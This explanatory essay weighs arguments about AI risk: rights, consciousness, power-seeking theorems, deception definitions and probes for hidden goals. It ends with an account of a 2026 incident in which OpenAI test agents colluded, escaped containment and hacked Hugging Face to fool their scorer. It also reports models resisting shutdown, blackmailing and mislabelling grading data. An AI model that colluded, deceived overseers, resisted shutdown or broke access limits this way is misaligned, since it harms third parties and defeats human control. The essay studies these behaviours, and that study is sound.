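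Without the word "believes", Suleyman's prediction is that training a model on text about its possible rights makes it more likely to resist when people correct it or shut it down. Worded this way, it no longer seems to contradict his claim in the same essay that AIs are "internally hollow" and have no "underlying motivations". The supporters of AI rights predict that a model will resist more if people refuse its requests or treat it badly. A hollow machine could behave in either of these ways.

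Researchers could test both predictions by training and treating otherwise identical models differently. Anthropic found that a model blackmailed less often after training on the company's principles for Claude, which counts against the idea that such documents make models ungovernable. The finding doesn't show what effect the passages about moral status had, because the training included much else.

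### Harm to the machines themselves

Some arguments work only if AI systems are conscious. People who worry about the welfare of these systems think we may be making them suffer. If we avoid the words "suffer" and "conscious", we might say instead that a system's internal states change and that it writes sentences about distress. Nobody has to care about that, any more than about a program that prints a sad face. But we may have no other words for suffering, so our failure to restate the worry doesn't show that it is empty.

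VanRullen points out that a conscious AI's experiences would not have to feel good or bad. If it experienced colours and shapes but never pleasure or pain, it could not suffer.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that creating conscious machines would be an ethical disaster, because it could bring new kinds of suffering into the world very quickly. He also thinks that digital computers probably can't be conscious. The same software can run on different hardware, but what a brain does can't be separated so neatly from what it is made of. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire to clear away chemical waste, so a silicon part that behaved exactly the same way would need its own metabolism. Seth adds that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is itself a kind of computation.

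If Seth is right, nobody needs to worry about the suffering of today's AI systems. But he says this is a minority view and there is no decisive argument for it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that current systems are probably not conscious, but they become less certain every year and don't think it's silly to worry about mistreating them. This is consistent with their warning about extinction, which doesn't depend on machines being conscious.

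The case for rights grounded in experience also depends on consciousness. (The law can grant rights on other grounds, as it does for companies, which have no experiences.) Suleyman (2026) wrote in March, in *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, that agents should have no more rights than his laptop. In November he repeated his warning against building conscious machines (Christopher, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*). But Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. So his dispute with supporters of AI rights is at least partly factual. It will be hard to settle, because models can be trained to deny being conscious or learn to claim that they are, which makes their own reports poor evidence either way.

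### When people only have to believe in the mind

Suleyman's March essay is mostly about how AI affects people. He describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which reported having more than a million agents within days of its launch. One agent called its forgetfulness "embarrassing", and another wrote in apparent anguish about whether to rebel against a person who made it write fake reviews. Suleyman argues that models produce text that sounds as though someone were behind it because they learn from human writing, much of it in the first person.

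He blames developers for making the effect stronger with emotional language, memories of past conversations and personalities that win people's trust. He expects many users to conclude that their AI is suffering or loves them, and to campaign for its rights. Society would then split between those people and those who disagree. None of this requires the machine to have a mind. Even if a product feels nothing, a company can exploit its customers' attachment to it to get them to spend more time or money.

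Seth argues that people respond to how an AI system behaves outwardly. As evidence, he says that nobody, as far as he knows, has ever called AlphaFold conscious. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is rather similar to a language model inside, but it doesn't talk.

Seth also gives a reason to doubt Suleyman's proposal that AI systems keep reminding users they are not sentient. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. The impression that a chatbot has feelings may likewise persist after users are told it has none. If so, reminders would change what people say they believe without changing how they respond, and developers would do better to remove the features that create the impression. This is only an analogy, but an experiment could test it by giving some users reminders and others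 a chatbot without those features.

Seth also sees a danger in ignoring the impression that a chatbot is conscious. Immanuel Kant thought that people could harm themselves by treating things that seem conscious as if they felt nothing. Someone who is cruel to a pleading chatbot every day may become crueller to people. This argument, too, holds whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

Critics who take AI welfare seriously reply that Suleyman's policy would be terrible if he is wrong about the machines. VanRullen notes that if AI systems aren't conscious, users need convincing that the systems only seem to be, and if they are, users need convincing that the systems deserve moral concern. Seth thinks we are more likely to see a mind that isn't there than to miss one that is, because chatbots resemble us in using language but aren't alive. His argument depends on his view that being alive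 matters more for consciousness than language does, which most of the critics would dispute.

VanRullen cites documented cases of people developing psychosis while using chatbots, and mentions online support groups. Some of the cases ended very badly. They show that serious harm can happen to some users, but not how often it does.

VanRullen also thinks that people who see their AI companions as conscious could spend less time with one another. In the most extreme scenario, so many people fall in love with AI that humanity stops reproducing. VanRullen reaches this scenario by taking the reasoning to its limit, not from data on how many people use AI companions or how the companions affect them.

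Other kinds of dependence don't involve any belief in a mind. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that people who rely on chatbots too much lose skills, and treats the effects on companionship as a separate problem. Drivers who rely on a satnav can forget how to read a map without believing that it has a mind. The paper recommends developing more AI systems that people don't converse with. That would probably reduce attachment more than it would prevent the loss of skills, since people can also come to rely on a tool that never talks.

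### Reassurance without a claim about minds

The argument that AI is harmless because it "only predicts" fails. A deleted file or a stolen password does the same harm whether or not the machine understood anything. This objection doesn't apply to other arguments against alarm, which don't depend on whether machines have minds.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the models can do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. This example holds whether or not the AI that found the drug is thinking. Their position builds on a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal"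 technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues say that AI does much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on open-ended ones, though they don't deny that models are improving quickly. When they had agents carry out AI research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Their claim is about capability, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about how long human institutions will slow AI's effects. Kulveit's team expects competition to push companies to remove slow human steps. Kapoor's team expects those steps to last long enough to matter, although it wants to speed up some of them, including drug trials. Data on how quickly companies let AI systems spend money, hire people or choose suppliers without approval would help show who is right.

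Slow adoption gives workers and governments time to adjust to a changing economy, but it is less reassuring about sudden accidents and misuse. Knight's router was already connected to the market, and the damage took 45 minutes. Criminals don't wait for a regulator's approval before they use a new tool. Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that slow adoption prevents such shocks, and they call society's resilience to them the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

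So being fairly calm about AI doesn't require denying that it thinks, and some people who deny it are still alarmed. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and reject the idea that there is a responsible way to use them. They object to the systems as a whole, to the companies that sell them and to the governments that increasingly depend on those companies.

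The table gives the least that each argument needs. Some people who make these arguments believe a good deal more.

| Argument | Least demanding sense of "thinks" it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| People will misuse AI | Performing the task | AI adds little to what attackers already have, or helps defenders at least as much |
| AI will cause serious accidents | Performing the task, even badly | Reliable checks stop harmful actions before the software carries them out |
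| People will gradually lose influence | Performing nearly all human work better or more cheaply | People stay better at much valuable work, or political opposition keeps them in charge |
| People will lose skills by relying on AI | Performing the task | Users keep their skills, or don't need them |
| AI will seek power | Goal-directed behaviour | Systems don't go after money, access or their own survival by new means when people block the old ones |
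| AI will deceive people | Goal-directed behaviour | False statements turn out to be ordinary errors that don't serve any consistent outcome |
| AI will resist control because of what people teach it about its status, or how they treat it | Goal-directed behaviour | Models resist equally often whatever the teaching or treatment |
| People may be making AI suffer | Consciousness, with experiences that feel good or bad | Good evidence that the systems have no such experiences |
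| AI deserves rights because of its experiences | Consciousness | Good evidence that the systems have no experiences |
| People will become attached to AI, and companies will exploit it | None, as long as people respond as if it had a mind | Attachment does users little harm, or plainer designs prevent it |
| AI is harmless because it only predicts | None, since it denies that AI understands or wants anything | One case of serious harm from a system that understands and wants nothing |
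| Institutions will slow AI's effects | None | Organisations quickly remove the human steps, or the harm doesn't have to pass through them |

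## Do arguments about power-seeking and deception need a machine with beliefs and goals?

Warnings that AI will seek power or deceive people seem to require a machine with beliefs and goals, because people normally do these things on purpose. Warnings about accidents don't, since Knight Capital's router lost the firm $460 million without having a goal. But the best-known argument about power-seeking is supposed to hold for machines very unlike people, whatever their designers built them to do.

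In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless someone deliberately prevented it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to keep people from turning it off.

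In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name *instrumental convergence* to the general idea that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means serve a wide range of goals. Examples include staying in operation and acquiring resources. A machine that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips will both get more done if nobody switches them off.

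Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults file a tax return because the trouble from not filing would interfere with almost anything else they want to do, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. So instrumental convergence doesn't imply that AI systems have anything like the "survival drive" described in headlines.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. None of those moves would stop someone from unplugging the machine, so more computing power would only make the program better at chess. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but an agent that can run commands on a computer can take a much wider range of actions, and in Palisade's tests several models used this ability to interfere with a shutdown.

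### A small case and the theorem behind it

Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three outcomes, A, B or C. Each of the four outcomes, including shutdown, has a reward, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest reward. We don't know the rewards, only that they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution.

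The agent accepts shutdown only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four. Nothing distinguishes the outcomes in advance, so the chance of that is one in four, and

P(stay on) = P(max(A, B, C) > shutdown) = 3/4

With *k* outcomes open instead of three, the probability is *k*/(*k* + 1), or about 99.9% for a thousand outcomes. The agent usually stays on because its favourite outcome is usually one it can reach only by staying on, not because it values survival for its own sake.

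This result depends on the agent being able to choose among A, B and C. If staying on led to one of them at random, the agent would compare shutdown with the average of the three and would stay on only half the time (assuming that high and low rewards are equally likely). The agent must also choose based on long-run reward. If it chose based only on the next moment's reward, it would compare being off with being on but not yet in A, B or C, and would again stay on half the time.

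*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that doesn't require a particular distribution of rewards, by counting the ways the rewards can be rearranged. In the small case, if the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, so staying on is best in the other 18. Roughly, the theorem concerns an agent that can end up in either of two sets of long-run outcomes, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Whatever the rewards are, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

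Researchers usually model shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and in such models most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man. If its usual scoring is replaced, the player still does best under most reward functions by not letting a ghost end the game at once, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. They attribute this tendency to the structure of the environment, not to human-like instincts.

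The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an agent that can always tell which state it is in. It describes optimal policies (rules for acting that no other rule would beat), and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also counts every rearrangement equally, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Ward points out that a system trained with a particular reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. For example, a model rewarded during training for writing programs that pass tests won't necessarily act to pass as many tests as possible once training ends.

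So we can't take the figure of three in four as an estimate of how often a trained model would resist shutdown. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes some of these assumptions, extending the results to cases where only some reward functions are plausible and to many non-optimal ways of making decisions. But Turner only speculates there that optimal policies would tend to take nearly all the available resources.

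The theorem doesn't require the machine to have much of a mind. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and it could be stored in a lookup table, as in Ned Block's imaginary machine. A machine following an optimal policy can therefore avoid shutdown without internally representing shutdown or anything else.

### Objections and a partial reply

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Predicting a catastrophe requires the stronger claim that many AI agents would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks that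 neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this. For example, an agent might stay switched on to reach a harmless outcome, such as saving whales.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow agrees that useful things are often not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

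Thorstad's most interesting objection is to counting outcomes. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the small case, nine ways to count sheep, each with its own reward, would make 12 outcomes in all, nine of them in Dreamland. By the counting argument, the agent would then go to Dreamland three times in four. If this prediction is right, designers can easily avoid the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. But it may be wrong, because a sensible agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep. In that case, the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

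A defender can answer that the differences between A, B and C are likely to matter for real goals, whereas the differences between ways of counting sheep are not. This seems right, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's goals, and the argument was supposed to work without such knowledge.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranged rewards describe agents that developers might easily have built. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to having them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. The same may be true of AI systems if their training teaches them values reasonably well, but the theorem doesn't cover how well training does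 this.

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and still finds only three general biases: the agent will lean towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that offer more choices later. The third bias can favour risking death. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

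Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that agents have reason to seek power. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If an agent that stays on can still get whatever shutdown would have given it, perhaps by doing nothing, then staying on is at least as good as shutdown for any agent that maximises its expected reward. For many such agents it is better, and some of them would accept a small risk to stay on.

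But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that we then can't always say which option gives more power. Suppose there are four outcomes again, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected reward two different agents can get.

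| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers to make it more likely. Predicting which option an agent will take therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

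Tarsney thinks the argument is more informative about a system with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would do better with that ability, unless gaining it requires great sacrifices or the agent already expects to do very well. The argument is much less informative about a world in which many agents limit one another's power. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza.

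Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals from change. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would tend to do so in many simple decisions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. Even if that is right, a system that chooses actions by forecasting how many paperclips will result would still give a low score to letting people change its goal, which is enough to predict that it would resist.

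The argument about power requires a system with *goal-directed behaviour*, meaning that its choices depend on where they lead and that it finds other ways to the same outcome when something blocks it. The system doesn't have to feel a wish to survive or have human-like beliefs. But a reward used in training doesn't show that a system has a goal in this sense, and neither does a single act that happens to prevent a shutdown. To predict how a trained system will behave, we also need evidence of which outcomes it works towards, how far ahead it looks and what else affects its choices.

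### Would an intelligent system understand what we meant?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could therefore pursue a stupid goal, which some people find hard to believe. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

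Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom also suggests that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it clearly works like a belief or a desire. This thesis therefore doesn't require a human-like mind either.

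The thesis is about what is possible, and it doesn't imply that an AI's goals will be strange or random. Gallow notes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad put a version of this case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, telling it to suppose that it was superintelligent and had only this aim. The model listed sensible strategies, and it refused when Thorstad asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. Thorstad concludes that we can't assume advanced systems will take instructions so literally.

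Simple systems have taken their rewards literally. Developers rewarded one for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad argues that language models understand much more about what people want, and that training on a wide range of situations leaves less room for such mistakes. This makes Russell's scenario less plausible for systems built on language models.

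But a model can understand a request without being guided by it, just as a con artist understands what the victim wants. In the grading task that Lynch and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.8 could evidently identify the correct label, but it usually gave a wrong one when the correct label would have trained refusals out of a model. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o shows what a model says in a chat about an imaginary case, which is weak evidence of what an agent will do in a laboratory.

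In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow. The premise that a superintelligent system would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether one's goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given ends. If the word means general intelligence throughout, the system could reconsider a foolish goal, so the orthogonality thesis is doubtful. If it means instrumental intelligence throughout, they doubt that the system would escape human control, although they accept that it could do a great deal of damage.

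We can test this charge by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The first premise becomes the claim that some system will predict, plan, persuade and engineer so much better than people that they can't stop it. The second becomes the claim that a system this good at them could work towards nearly any outcome. Both premises now refer to the same abilities, so the argument no longer shifts between two meanings of "intelligence".

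Müller and Cannon could reply that a system able to outwit people at everything must also be able to question its own goals. But a system can question a goal without being inclined to give it up. A paperclip maker that evaluates whether to keep making paperclips needs some standard for deciding, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will keep making them. The mathematician Olle Häggström also defended the risk argument against Müller and Cannon in 2021.

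Someone may still hold that moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom answers that a very good planner might lack whatever ability such understanding requires. So Müller and Cannon have identified a premise that needs evidence, though they haven't shown that the argument is invalid. Perhaps the training that makes a system broadly capable also tends to give it decent aims. A definition of intelligence can't settle that, but researchers can investigate it by studying trained systems.

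### Deception with and without intention

Researchers also disagree about whether a system needs beliefs and intentions to deceive. Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI deception*, count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They chose a definition that doesn't depend on whether the system has beliefs or goals. Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, follow a philosophical tradition that defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe.

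Suppose a customer service chatbot, trained to get high ratings, has learned to end every reply to a complaint with "Your refund has gone through" because customers who read that sentence give it five stars. Often there is no refund. Nothing in the chatbot keeps track of whether the money was sent or what the customer thinks, and it writes the sentence only because training rewarded it.

This is deception under Park and colleagues' definition, since the chatbot regularly causes false beliefs and does so because of the ratings, but not under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the chatbot doesn't intend the customer to believe anything. Conversely, a system that tells only one deliberate lie meets Ward and colleagues' requirement of intention but is hardly systematic, as Park and colleagues' definition requires.

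The customer loses the same money in either case, so a regulator who wants to stop false messages about refunds can use the broader definition. But intention matters for predicting what the chatbot will do next. Suppose the customer replies, "I've checked my account and there's nothing there." A chatbot with only the habit will probably repeat the sentence or move on to whatever usually follows a complaint. A chatbot that intends to keep the customer believing in the refund will try something else, such as blaming a delay at the bank or inventing a reference number.

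Ward and colleagues suggest another test, which is roughly to ask whether the system would still act as it does if the result were guaranteed anyway. If the customer already believes the money has arrived, a chatbot that writes the sentence to create that belief no longer has a reason to write it, while one that writes it out of habit still will.

These tests don't require language, let alone consciousness. Ward's paper on AI personhood retells a story from Dennett about a dog that scratches at the door as if it wants to go out, then jumps into its owner's chair when he gets up. The dog may intend him to believe that it wants to go out, or it may have learned only that scratching gets him out of the chair. If he stays seated one evening and the dog fetches its lead, the first explanation becomes more plausible.

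For the argument that AI systems will get past the people who check them, the difference is crucial. A fixed habit of writing false sentences is fairly easy to catch, because a checker who spots it once can look for it again. A system that intends its checkers to believe something false may change its method whenever they find the old one. That is *goal-directed behaviour* whose outcome is a state of someone else's mind, and it requires the system to keep track, in some functional sense, of what other people believe. (Courts have their own tests of intent, which needn't match this one.)

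### Looking for beliefs and goals inside a model

One weakness of behavioural tests is that a system may pass them because its training covered similar cases. Measuring its internal activity can help, but Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

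Even identifying the whole proposition a system represents doesn't show whether the system believes it or wants it to be true. Chalmers gives the example of a model that represents that banks often refuse loans to members of some group. The model may take this to be true, in which case it may help to expose discrimination, or it may be trying to bring it about. Philosophers call states such as believing something or wanting it to be true *propositional attitudes*. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a long-term project to build tools that record a system's most relevant attitudes as they change.

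He expects the project to need looser versions of "belief" and "desire". On his view, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, whether or not it has a mind. This standard for having a goal is looser than one based on goal-directed behaviour, so a log could list many goals that have no bearing on whether a system seeks power.

Chalmers also distinguishes active attitudes from stored ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the current activity and stored ones in the weights. A log of activity during ordinary work could therefore miss a goal that becomes active only when someone threatens to shut the system down.

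Researchers could tell a belief from a goal by altering a system's internal state and checking whether this changes the means it uses, which would suggest a belief, or the outcome it works towards, which would suggest a goal. In the refund chatbot, they would first look for a state that differs according to whether the money was really sent. If they switched that state from "not sent" to "sent" and the chatbot stopped trying to send the money, the state would be working like a belief about the refund. To find a goal, they would keep the facts the same and look for a state that changes what the chatbot works towards. With that state altered, the chatbot might use whatever means were available to get the customer paid, instead of to get five stars.

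The evidence for belief-like states is better than the evidence for goals. The experiment that swapped Texas for California found a state that works like a belief, and the studies of couplets and of "an" before "accountant" found states that work like short plans. But a plan to end a line with "rabbit" lasts only a few words, while the argument about power-seeking concerns aims that persist through a long task despite obstacles.

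Reading an attitude from a model's activity without changing anything is less reliable. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested simple programs that other researchers had trained to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true. The programs did badly when the statements contained "not", so they had probably learned to detect something other than truth.

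Later attempts to detect deception have done better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. When set to raise a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their tests. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. A detector like this may respond to the topic of deception, or to the model playing a dishonest character, rather than to an intention to mislead.

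Researchers have come closest to testing for a lasting goal by planting one in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing supposed flaws in the programs that score AI responses, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws but not others. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit, as we would expect if it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from these programs rather than a set of separate habits.

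Four teams who didn't know about the objective then tried to find it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by examining its internal activity, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. This suggests that access to a model's internals and training data can reveal a goal that conversation doesn't. But Marks and colleagues had put the goal there, so they could check the teams' answers. When a developer trains a model in the ordinary way, there is no known answer to check against, so a team that finds no dangerous goal can't be sure whether the model lacks one or the tools missed it.

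## What did "going rogue" explain about the 2026 Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's computers. People had to infer the agents' goal from what they did, because no researcher had planted one for others to find. Within a week, people were describing the event in very different ways.

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents became active on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to "an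 autonomous AI agent system" whose owner the company could not yet name.

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that the agents were its own and described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". At that point it thought the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the ExploitGym answers. They had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public.

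### Five descriptions of one event

Early headlines disagreed about whether the AI had gone rogue. On 22 July, The Philadelphia Inquirer published *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Three days later, a Live Science headline said that the model "didn't go rogue".

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). The singularity is the supposed point when AI overtakes human intelligence and technological progress becomes unpredictable. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected this remark to the break-in, but Altman doesn't mention the break-in in the words quoted. In September he told Axios (2026) that the break-in wasn't an incident "that people can project all sorts of things onto".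 He called for caution because of how quickly the models are improving.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, published on 27 July, that a language model can't break into anything, because "all it does is generate reasonable next tokens". In his account, the model came up with an odd but rational plan, as these models often do, and a control program called a harness carried it out. Newport thinks "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness", and cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a possible "breakaway hacking incident".

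Scott Alexander disagreed in *The Hugging Face Incident*, also published in July, on Astral Codex Ten. He had argued in February that "it only predicts" confuses levels, and he now called the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways nobody intended. In his view, models get goals from later training on jobs such as coding and hacking, where companies reward success. Some people objected that the system was only doing what OpenAI told it to. Alexander replied that the same is true of the imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips.

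The neuroscientist Anil Seth was more concerned about the vocabulary, and wrote in early August that language such as "going rogue" "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is" (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *'Going rogue'*). Ahmed adds that such language is convenient for AI companies because it makes human responsibility seem to disappear, which Rumman Chowdhury calls "moral outsourcing".

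None of the five descriptions comes with a full forecast, but each suggests one:

| Description | Will it happen again? | Remedy | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" headlines | Yes, but the word doesn't tell us when | An off switch | The machine |
| Altman's singularity | Expect surprises of every kind as models improve | Release models only as fast as safety work allows (his view in September) | Nobody in particular |
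| Newport's careless company | Yes, where companies run hacking tests without firm limits | Better containment and supervision | OpenAI |
| Alexander's misaligned agent | Yes, at other companies and on other tasks, with worse results as models improve | Training that doesn't reward success by any means, and laws on audits, incident reports and off switches | The developers |
| Seth's warning | No forecast of incidents, but people will find control harder if they keep talking this way | Plainer language | The people who build and instruct the systems |

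Newport and Alexander agree about most of what happened. Both say that OpenAI set the task, removed the usual safeguards and failed to contain the agents, and that the model produced a plan nobody had asked for. Neither thinks the model acted out of malice, and neither was very surprised. Their accounts are compatible, and Justin Cappos combines them in NYU's *What Went Wrong*. He says that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless trained otherwise, and that competition gives companies little incentive to add safety controls on their own.

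Newport and Alexander disagree about which other situations resemble the break-in. Newport sees it as a badly supervised hacking test, and concludes that people outside cybersecurity have "not much to personally worry about". Alexander sees it as the behavior of a system trained to succeed. A bank that uses agents to process loans has little reason to worry if Newport is right, because it doesn't run hacking tests, but it has some reason if Alexander is right, because its agents may also have been trained to succeed.

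Newport and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider the models unpredictable, but they draw opposite conclusions. Newport is calm because he thinks unpredictable plans are a familiar problem that careful engineers can contain. Yampolskiy told Kahn and Forlini (*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026) that he expects more incidents like the break-in because the models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable".

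### What the investigators found in August

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers had spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board the agents had improvised. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

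The report also corrected the July account of the motive. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They kept going because they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues say the agents were wrong about the check, so some might have passed without attacking anyone.

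Attributing beliefs and goals to the agents helps explain their behaviour. If they only wanted the answers, they should have stopped once they had them. It makes sense that they carried on if they were working towards a passing score and believed that the scorer would inspect their methods. These beliefs and goals need only be functional. "Gone rogue" and "only predicts" would fit equally well whether the agents stopped or carried on.

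The evidence for the motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can be misleading. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The original account was partly right, because GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak found that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or other agents' records.

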